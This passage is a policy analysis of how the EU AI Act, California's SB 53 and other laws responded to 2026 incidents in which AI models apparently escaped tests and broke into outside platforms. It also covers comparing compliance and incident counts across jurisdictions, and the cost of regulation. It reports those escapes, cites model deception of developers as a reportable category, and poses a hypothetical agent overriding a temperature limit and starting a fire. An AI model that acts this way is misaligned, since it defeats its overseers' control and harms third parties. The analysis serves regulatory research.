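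California has not published the number of incidents that companies have reported under SB 53. The California Legislature's summary of the bill states that incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, which lets citizens request government documents. The exemption also covers whistleblowers' reports and developers' assessments of the risks from models they use internally. But SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregate information about incidents every year, starting in 2027.

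That publication may list few incidents for the year, even though the governor describes the problem as urgent. In November the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If the Hugging Face case fell below the threshold, most of them probably did too.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI. One of the suit's claims is public nuisance, a legal concept centuries older than SB 53, so the state could have brought that claim without any AI law.

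### The Commission's questions and the possible investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

It isn't clear how these requests relate to the ones from August. In a speech on October 14, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. On October 9, she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The August requests may therefore have already covered the incidents. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing'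 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the break-ins to October.

By late November the Commission was asking more specific questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

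These questions are good ones because outsiders don't know the number of incidents, which is the most basic fact about the problem. The answers about changed practices would also give the AI Office a dated account from each company of what it changed and why, which researchers badly need. Researchers won't see any of the answers unless the Commission publishes them.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, but the Commission had not opened them by December 6. Stanciuc reports that the decision could come in December or be delayed until January, and quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

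Opening a proceeding would be the first step towards a possible fine. It would not mean that the Commission had found a breach, and the Commission could close the proceeding if it found no grounds for a fine. The Commission doesn't need an open proceeding to use its other powers, so it could already have evaluated the models involved. An open letter from three civil-society groups, summarised by Uuk, urges EU leaders to make sure that the Commission does more than ask questions. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check these, for instance on compute use and test results.

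### Does the AI Act cover tests inside a company?

The Commission's case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exclusion. Both of the summer's incidents happened during tests, so the lawyers cited by Constantin doubt that the Act covers the incidents.

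Lawmakers had a good reason for the exemption. A company can't know what a model can do until it has tested it, and they didn't want a laboratory to need a full set of compliance documents for every experiment. The Act also requires dangerous tests, and a developer that had to treat every alarming result as a possible offence might test less.

Several parts of the EU AI Act support the Commission's position that the Act can apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the Act never applied before release. A recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

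The exemption also depends on whether the model was already on the market when OpenAI tested it. If OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, in the EU, later tests of it didn't take place "before" release, and the exemption would be hard to apply. OpenAI's position is much stronger for the other model involved, which was unreleased. However, the Commission counts a developer's further training as part of the same model, which would weaken OpenAI's position if the unreleased model was an updated version of one already on the market, but not if OpenAI had trained it from scratch.

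The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the argument that this exclusion applies here looks weak. A model that enters another company's systems is acting in the real world, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for this to happen.

Stanciuc describes another route, which people familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested to Bloomberg. The incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be that the developer had not properly assessed what its models might do in such a test, or had not protected against it, rather than the test or the escape itself. This seems the Commission's best argument, particularly against a company that already has models with systemic risk on the market and a safety framework that is supposed to cover them.

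The companies could also argue that the Commission can't punish them for the incidents, which took place before its power to fine began. A failure that continued after that date, such as poor containment that a company didn't fix, would be easier to penalise. That may be why the Commission is asking what the companies have changed since the incidents.

If the research exemption covers these two incidents, EU law would begin to apply to a model only after its release, when the company has finished its main safety tests. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and the 2026 incidents show that such models can affect outsiders during that period. Only the EU's courts can settle whether the exemption applies, and a case would have to reach them first.

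### California's proposals of November 2026

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The order also convened four outside experts and directed agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

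The result came on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

- The state, instead of the companies, should set baseline safety standards for all AI developers.
- Independent organisations should test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incidents and have verified ways to contain and shut down their models.
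- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The recommended baseline standards differ greatly from SB 53, which relies on frameworks that companies write themselves. They would leave companies less room to defend themselves by interpreting their own promises, as OpenAI, Google and xAI did. The recommendations also explicitly cover training and development, where it is unclear how far EU law applies.

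The power to order a shutdown has attracted the most attention, but it would have made little difference to the incidents of 2026. An official can use it only after learning that something has gone wrong. In the RubyGems case the public found out after four months, and in the Hugging Face case the law didn't require a report to the state. The emergency power therefore depends on a less dramatic proposal, wider incident reporting. A shutdown order also couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded, and neither could the federal directive against Fable 5.

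The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the industry still objects to mandatory standards, so it is uncertain what will become law. Congress could also override any law California passes.

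### Did the laws fail their first test?

It is easy to argue that regulators have failed. Developers with models on the EU market had been required to mitigate systemic risks for almost a year when their models entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI didn't report one of its incidents to the AI Office, and outsiders revealed it instead. California's reporting rule didn't cover the kind of event that had most recently worried legislators. After more than four months, the Commission has not opened a proceeding.

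The failure of reporting is more damaging to the case for these laws than the incidents themselves, because reporting is what SB 53 was supposed to do well and the gap is visible without years of data. The incidents don't show that a safety standard for tests fails, since SB 53 contains no such standard. The Commission also had no power to fine anyone when the incidents occurred, and a handful of incidents can't show whether there would have been more without the laws.

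Supporters of SB 53 can answer that the law was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about risks to inform later policy, but says California still has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The state had a set of much stronger proposals within eleven months of the law taking effect, so supporters can argue that the system worked roughly as intended.

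The sequence of events fits that account, but Newsom acted on public news, none of which is known to have come from a report under SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the main incidents themselves, and security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident. Without the new laws, OpenAI might have kept quiet about the Hugging Face incident, but the victim was another technology company that could have disclosed it. California would probably have ended up with similar proposals if SB 53 had never passed.

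SB 53 probably made a smaller contribution. The state had to say that a widely reported break-in was below the law's threshold, which showed legislators exactly which definition to change. The law had also given the Office of Emergency Services a role in AI safety, and the agency that wrote the November recommendations consulted that office. These benefits fall far short of a working system for producing evidence.

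The evidence that the AI Act has produced information is stronger. OpenAI notified the AI Office of its most serious known incident, and the Commission could demand answers when the voluntary documents fell short. No American state got as much information through its AI law. But so far the information has stayed with the Commission and hasn't led to a public finding, a corrective order or a proposal to close the research exemption. If the investigations open and the Commission publishes what it learns, outsiders will be able to compare the official account with what the two companies chose to disclose in July.

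## Can results be compared between jurisdictions with different thresholds?

Compliance rates from California and the EU aren't directly comparable because each law covers a different group of developers. The same conduct by the same companies can produce a rate of 33 percent in the EU and 100 percent in California. Incident counts are also hard to compare, because an event that a developer must report in one jurisdiction may not count as an incident in another. Researchers can correct for some of these differences, but each correction discards some of the little data available.

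### What does each law cover?

The table's American entries come from the laws themselves: SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025); the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU entries come partly from a CSIS comparison of nine state bills, codes and voluntary frameworks. Most of the South Korean entries come from comments by BSA, a software industry group, on a draft government notice (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026).

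| | EU | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^23 FLOP as a guide for basic duties, 10^25 for safety duties | More than 10^26 operations | 10^26 FLOP, plus two further conditions | None; covers generative AI services open to the public |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for framework duties; none for basic transparency and incident reports | None for safety duties | None |
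| Power to designate smaller models | Yes | No | No | Not needed |
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; loss of control | Harm to life, physical safety and fundamental rights | Prohibited content, unlawful training data |
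| Catastrophic harm | No fixed figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No fixed figure | Not the legal test |
| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or tampering with or theft of model weights, that kills or injures; deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Draft: a failure that harms life, safety or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety | Not comparable |
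| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | California 15 days, the others 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Draft: 24 hours, with follow-ups within 7 and 15 days | Not comparable |

China fits badly into most of these rows because its rules mainly concern what a service says to the public.

The details are easy to get wrong. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the deadline in the enacted text is 72 hours. CSIS also describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Anyone who relied on that description would leave out smaller companies with a frontier model, which must still produce transparency and incident reports.

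The definition of an incident may not be the same for every developer in the EU. BSA quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists four kinds of harm and doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting these breaches. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report a breach with no other serious consequences.

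South Korea's definition was still a draft on August 24, when BSA asked the science ministry to postpone it. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, so it has an interest in a narrow definition, but its main objection is reasonable. The draft doesn't say how badly an incident has to affect fundamental rights, which under the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, expression and property. One company might therefore report hundreds of wrong answers while another reports nothing. BSA also warns that companies might assess fewer risks to have less to report.

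CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current American state law. That is right overall, but California may count some incidents that the EU doesn't. California's category for models that deceive their developers doesn't require any harm, whereas the EU's list consists of harms and breaches, so the same deception might not be reportable there.

### Four invented models

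Suppose four companies each sell one general-purpose model in both the EU and California. Only the company with $5 billion in revenue has written and published a full safety framework. The other three have none.

| Training compute | Duties in the EU | Duties in California |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Basic documentation and copyright duties | None under SB 53 |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Full safety duties | None under SB 53 |
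| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue $200 million | Full safety duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue $5 billion | Full safety duties | Full safety duties, including a published framework |

The EU expects a framework, or something equally good, from three of the companies, and one provides it, so the compliance rate is 33 percent. California expects a framework from only one company, which provides it, so the rate is 100 percent. Both rates are accurate, and they differ because each jurisdiction counts a different set of companies.

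Other denominators give other answers. Half of the companies above 10^26 FLOP have a framework, and so do a quarter of all four.

These rates can also change even if no company changes its conduct. If the Commission designated the smallest model as having systemic risk, the EU's rate would fall from one in three to one in four, so a regulator that used its powers more actively would appear to be doing worse. If the Commission instead accepted an argument that the second model is not among the most advanced, the rate would rise to one in two. And if the third company's revenue passed $500 million, California's rate would drop from 100 to 50 percent the following year, because SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year.

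A real improvement can be just as hard to see. Suppose the $200 million company writes a safety framework because EU law requires one. The EU's rate rises from one in three to two in three, but California's stays at 100 percent, even though Californians use the company's model too.

Even the EU figure is accurate only if outsiders know which companies have a framework. Signatories of the Code may have sent theirs only to the AI Office, so a researcher who counted published frameworks might find that one company in three had complied when all three had.

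The denominators are also uncertain for real companies. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's data in May 2026 had three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That puts about 18 models in the EU's top class and three, from two companies, above California's threshold. But Epoch AI has also published an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which would leave xAI as the only company on California's list. SB 53 most likely covers at least five companies. If one of those five had no framework, California's compliance rate would be 80 percent on the full list. Depending on which company it was, the rate would be 50 or 100 percent on the two-company list and 0 or 100 percent on the list with only xAI.

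South Korea has an extreme version of this problem. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere met the country's standard of 10^26 FLOP, though the government expected some to do so soon. Epoch AI's estimates already put Grok 3 and Grok 4 well above that figure. Perhaps the government didn't accept outside estimates, or was considering the law's other conditions. A model must also use the most advanced technology and risk a broad and serious effect on life, safety and fundamental rights. With no covered models, there is no compliance rate to calculate. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that a threshold ten times the EU's ensures that very few models will ever qualify.

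### One factory fire

Suppose a chemical company uses one of these models as an agent to run a plant. The agent overrides a temperature limit and starts a fire that destroys $200 million of equipment but injures nobody.

In the EU, the developer would have to report this incident as serious harm to property if the model carries systemic risk, and would have to do so within 15 days if it has signed the Code. In California, it would not be a critical safety incident, because nobody was killed or injured, the damage was under $1 billion and the model didn't deceive its developer. New York and Illinois use the same definition. South Korea's draft might require a report within 24 hours if the ministry counted the loss as a violation of property rights.

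A bigger fire still might not count in California. Damage above $1 billion counts only if the model also did one of a few listed things: gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, not arson. The state would have to decide whether overriding a temperature limit amounts to evading the user's control.

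If the four hypothetical models each cause one $200 million fire, the EU records three incidents and California records none. The EU total leaves out one fire because the developer of the smallest model has no duty to report incidents. A reader could not tell from these totals that there were four fires, or that the same models were on sale in both places. The Hugging Face break-in had a similar result in July, when OpenAI notified the AI Office but California said the case was below its reporting threshold.

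Dividing incidents by the number of covered models doesn't solve the problem, and in California and Illinois it could add another. Both states' laws encourage developers to report incidents that involve models below the threshold. If developers do, the state's total could include those incidents even though the denominator excludes the models involved.

The three states share a definition, which seems to make their reports much easier to compare with one another, but they also cover the same companies and mostly the same events. A developer that loses control of a model sold nationwide may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so a researcher who added up the three totals could count one event three times without being able to tell.

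That overlap allows a check on reporting. If New York recorded eight incidents in a year and California recorded three, the explanation would more likely be that a company had failed to report to one of them, or that the two agencies had classified the same facts differently, than that safety really differed. The first comparison will have to wait until 2028, because California's annual reports begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

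A federal reporting rule could make California's and New York's report counts hard to compare. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, even one that doesn't require developers to report to the state. New York allows this too, but requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports. If developers chose to use such a standard, California's count might fall towards zero while New York's continued as before.

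### What happens when a company follows the strictest law everywhere?

A developer that sells one model worldwide often has no reason to run a separate safety programme for each market. If it follows the strictest rules everywhere, people in other jurisdictions get some of the benefit. Because of this spillover, comparing jurisdictions understates the effect of the strictest rules.

Suppose the $5 billion company would run five safety tests on each model without any law. EU law leads it to run nine, and it sells the same tested model in California. A researcher who compares the two markets would correctly count nine tests in both but might wrongly conclude that the EU's rules had no effect. Another researcher compares California before and after SB 53, correctly counts four extra tests, and credits them to SB 53, even though it required none of them.

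A study could easily make something like the second mistake with Anthropic's compliance framework. If it scored the framework by the number of risks covered, it would credit SB 53 for harmful manipulation, a risk that only the EU's Code includes.

Spillover also happens between American states. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted copy of their annual audit on their websites, where Californians will also be able to read it. California's law only requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks.

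Jurisdictions can resemble each other for reasons other than spillover. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its approach, noting that President Biden's 2023 executive order set the compute threshold that most American bills still use, and that many of the same people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and afterwards chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the California report that shaped SB 53. If a company adds a test that both EU and Californian law favour, it may be responding to either law, or to the experts who advised on both.

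Spillover is easiest to identify when a requirement exists in only one jurisdiction. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, but California and New York do not. If developers that had never done this began doing it for all their American users in 2027, the Illinois law would be the likely cause. A study of California's SB 53 could then exclude that change.

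Some duties have little effect outside the state that imposes them. New York and Illinois both require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state agency, and a filing in New York does nothing for people in Illinois. Researchers could therefore compare filings in the two states with little distortion from spillover, but they would learn about compliance with a paperwork requirement rather than about safety.

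### How could researchers compare results more fairly?

One remedy is to compare only the companies that every law covers in full. In the invented example, that leaves only the $5 billion company, so the compliance rate is 100% in both places. This removes the contradiction, but it also excludes the two companies that the laws treat differently. Any benefit from the EU's lower threshold would come from covering companies like those, so this method can't detect it.

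The companies that remain are also a poor test of a law's effects. There are perhaps five, all among the richest in the industry, and all had safety frameworks before any law required them. They are also the most likely to run a single safety programme worldwide, so comparing their conduct in two jurisdictions will usually show no difference, whatever effect the laws have had. The method works better for comparing regulators. If one company reported six incidents to the AI Office and none to California, officials could review the six to check whether different definitions explained the gap.

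**One common definition of an incident** would make official counts comparable only if it were narrow enough for every law to collect the events it covers. Nobody can apply the EU's wider definition to California's records if the factory fire was never reported there. A common definition would therefore exclude the $200 million fire from the EU's count, and probably the harmless deception from California's. The remaining incidents would be mostly deaths, injuries and disasters, and hopefully there will be almost none of these anywhere. Counts near zero would be comparable, but they would provide very little evidence about either law.

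Researchers could apply a wider definition to incidents that become public through journalists, victims or outside security experts. The definition would be the same in both jurisdictions, but the count would miss incidents that companies kept private and would depend on how closely reporters in each jurisdiction follow AI.

Regulators could make reports easier to compare, with little extra work, by recording the same basic facts about each one: the number of people hurt, the estimated damage, the type of model, and whether the company was using it internally. The three state laws already require the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the agencies published totals by reason, outsiders could at least distinguish incidents of deception from those involving physical harm. But there are so few companies and incidents that these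 totals might reveal who was involved, and all three laws limit what the agencies can publish.

The third remedy, **reporting absolute numbers beside rates**, should be standard practice because it takes almost no extra work. A reader who sees "one of three" and "one of one" can tell that both places have one framework and that the EU expected three. Readers lose a simple ranking, but that ranking was misleading. Absolute incident counts have their own bias, since the EU has more than ten times California's population and would probably have more incidents under identical laws. Reporting absolute numbers also requires a list of covered companies, which no regulator seems to have published.

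Researchers studying conduct would do better to start from a fixed list of models than from the laws. They would choose the models by size or ability, check all of them for the same safety practices, and then note which laws apply to each. In the invented example, they would find that one company in four has a framework, whichever jurisdiction's laws they were studying. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index already works roughly like this, because it scores companies on the same criteria wherever they are based.

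A fixed list of companies would also keep results comparable when the law changes. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If the legislature raised the compute threshold, California's compliance rate would change immediately, but the results for the fixed list would not. The drawback is that a fixed list measures conduct rather than compliance, because some companies on it would have no legal duty to do what the researcher was checking. Those companies would also have less reason to disclose whether they did it.

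None of these methods removes spillover. A fixed list can show that conduct improved, but it can't show which jurisdiction's law deserves the credit.

### Does it help that the laws are becoming more alike?

CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frameworks it compared, which makes documents easier to compare: a written safety framework, publication of at least part of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The three state laws list the same ten framework topics, including security for unreleased model weights and risks from internal use, so one checklist works for all three. CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who found that several companies' frameworks matched much of the Code's safety chapter, so a checklist for both the US and the EU looks feasible.

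Only three of the nine texts that agree are enacted laws, though a fourth, the EU's Code, has some legal standing. The other five are California's vetoed SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed, the voluntary Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The nine don't include any South Korean or Chinese law.

Similar headings can also cover different duties. The AI Act requires mitigation itself, while SB 53 holds a large developer only to the commitments in its own framework. Two companies could both be marked as doing "risk mitigation" when one reduced a risk to a level it had to justify to a regulator and the other kept a vague commitment. A useful checklist would have to record what each company committed to do and whether it did it, which takes much more work than checking for a heading.

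The convergence doesn't extend to scope, and differences in scope produced the 33 and 100 percent figures. CSIS summarises its findings as agreement on how to govern a model but disagreement on what to govern. Within the United States, though, even scope is now nearly uniform, and the American Enterprise Institute also favours mandatory transparency, so a future federal law might well look similar.

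Uniform rules make measurements comparable, but they also make it harder to find out whether the rules work, because researchers learn about a rule's effect by comparing places that have it with places that don't. If every jurisdiction required the same framework from the same five companies, researchers would have no place without the rule to use for comparison. New York's removal of its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm made its law easier to compare with California's, but it also ended the chance to learn whether such a ban helps.

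The remaining differences may be most useful for studying companies whose largest model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because the EU's safety duties apply to them and the American ones don't. Very few companies qualify, since several of the fifteen or so models in that range belong to companies that also have larger ones. Mistral is one, according to public compute estimates. Unlike the five companies that SB 53 most likely covers, it had published no safety framework by June 2026, and whether it has submitted one to the Commission is not public.

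## What have the rules cost?

The best-measured costs of European rules on AI come from privacy law. No well-documented delay to an AI product in the EU is clearly due to the AI Act. That may change, because the most thorough study of delays ends before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for models.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It saw no legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for collecting masses of personal data to train the model. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban was sudden and covered one country, so economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries, which is rarely possible with AI rules.

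In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a packaged version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 percent, in the first two business days. People usually quote this as a 50 percent fall in programmers' output, but it is one narrow measure. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change in those two days, and no measure changed significantly over the next three business days.

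Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reaches a quite different result. It used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. The share of Italian users who did any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, from an average of about 23 percent. That rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 4 percent.

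The effect varied with programmers' experience and with the measure used. Less experienced programmers (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. But Italian programmers as a whole became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or other small task) on a given day.

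One possible reason novices did better without ChatGPT is that it gave them bad code they couldn't recognise as bad. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They can't rule out that ChatGPT simply distracted novices. Models are far better at coding now, so losing access to one would probably hurt programmers, including novices, more than it did in 2023.

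The effect on novices shrank within days, perhaps because they regained access to ChatGPT. Italian searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available throughout the ban.

Financial analysts seem to have lost more. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary by the investment firm Mirova of an earlier paper by the same team, reports that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent. Share prices also reflect investors' guesses about how long a ban will last, so that figure does not measure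 the output lost in four weeks.

These studies don't estimate the cost of the AI Act or SB 53. The Italian authority made one product unavailable across the country overnight, whereas the newer laws mostly require tests, documents and reports while the product stays on sale. The Italian results are a better guide to the cost of the Commission ordering a popular model off the market.

### Delayed and withheld releases

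GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them (about 41) in the EU and 7 percent (about 26) in the UK. These counts are consistent with the study's total of 68 cases if a release held back in both markets counts twice.

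The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially for companies that trained on personal data. It affected images, audio and video more than text.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the AI Act among the laws that companies most often cite for delays, along with data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. But GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. Although the Act's duties on models applied only in the last ten months of the data, delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly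 released model in the EU. If the new duties had seriously deterred releases, some sign should have appeared by then.

Most of the delays also seem to have had little effect on access to the best models. By GovAI's count, the EU lacked the top-ranked model only once, in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the web there 71 days late, though developers in the EU could build on it from the first day.

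It is harder to tell whether the companies' explanations are true. GovAI worked from public sources, and many European policymakers think companies slow their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Meta is the most likely to have done this, since it delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. In 2024 it withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU but not from the UK, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The EU and the UK have nearly the same data protection law, but GovAI's explanation is that EU regulators enforced it more aggressively and were slower to clarify it. That is a fair reason for caution, but a company trying to make a political point would also have withheld the models.

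OpenAI's video generator Sora was not available in the EU or the UK when it launched in December 2024. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's legal landscape in general for its absence. OpenAI released Sora in both markets at the end of February 2025, months before the AI Act's duties on model providers began.

The clearest case from 2026 is Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. In June, Apple said it would not offer the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no launch date. Apple had held back AI features there before (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Those features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

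Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. It said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to open users' data to any virtual assistant without essential protections, and that officials had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the law stops it from launching new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since a law can allow a launch but attach conditions that a company won't accept.

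The AI Act probably didn't cause Apple's delay of Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that Europeans will get the assistant on Macs. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as much as to phones, but the Digital Markets Act doesn't, because the Commission has designated Apple's phone and tablet software and not its Mac software.

A restriction can also be the law's intended result. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* recounts that X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its Grok models after Ireland's data protection regulator took the company to court. Counting delayed products shows the drawbacks of such rules but not their benefits to the public.

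### What does compliance cost a developer?

Some initial evidence comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which drew on 15 interviews and a workshop in autumn 2025 with companies and civil-society groups. Companies complained of redundant paperwork and high compliance costs. Other themes included longer development times, sceptical investors, firms avoiding AI products altogether and "calculated non-compliance".

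The study's fifteen interviews can show what companies find burdensome, but not how much the rules cost them. The study covers the whole AI Act, not only the rules for general-purpose models, and many of the complaints concern the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the work.

As an invented example, suppose compliance takes a developer of the most advanced models 20 full-time staff at €200,000 each, plus €2 million for outside testing, or €6 million a year. For a company whose only large expense is one €50 million training run, that would add 12 percent to the cost of the run. Anthropic recently spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months, and €6 million would be less than 0.02 percent of a year's spending at that rate. Even if compliance cost ten times as much, the expense would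 be minor for a company of that size, so the burden is a serious concern mainly for companies like the first.

Even these figures overstate the cost the law adds, because part of the €6 million would pay for tests the developer would have run anyway. For the leading companies, the extra cost may be mostly legal fees and paperwork.

Delaying a model's release could cost a developer far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra €100 million a month, holding it back for two weeks to finish an evaluation would cost up to €50 million, or about eight years of the compliance budget above. A shortage of qualified evaluators could cause such delays. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of evaluators as thin, and the Illinois audits will add to demand from 2028.

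### Do differing state laws add much?

The White House wants a federal law to replace the "patchwork" of state rules, partly to reduce companies' compliance costs. CSIS notes that states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects. A company that sells hiring software and chatbots in many states could well face a confusing set of duties. The cost argument is much weaker for frontier model developers, because the core duties in California, New York and Illinois overlap almost completely.

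It helps to separate the cost of laws that differ from the cost of laws that are strict.

| Difference between the three states | What the developer does | Would identical state laws save money? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports due in 15 days or in 72 hours | Reports within 72 hours everywhere | Very little |
| Three agencies receive incident reports | Files the same incident up to three times | No, only a shared filing system would |
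| New York and Illinois require disclosure statements | Files two statements | No, for the same reason |
| Only Illinois requires an annual audit | Hires an auditor | Only if Illinois dropped the audit |

The audit is probably the largest cost, and it comes from the strictness of the rules rather than from differences between states. Developers would still have to pay an auditor if every state copied Illinois. The federal FRONTIER bill also includes audits. The industry regards outside checks as a burden. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's bill required third-party evaluation and that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition.

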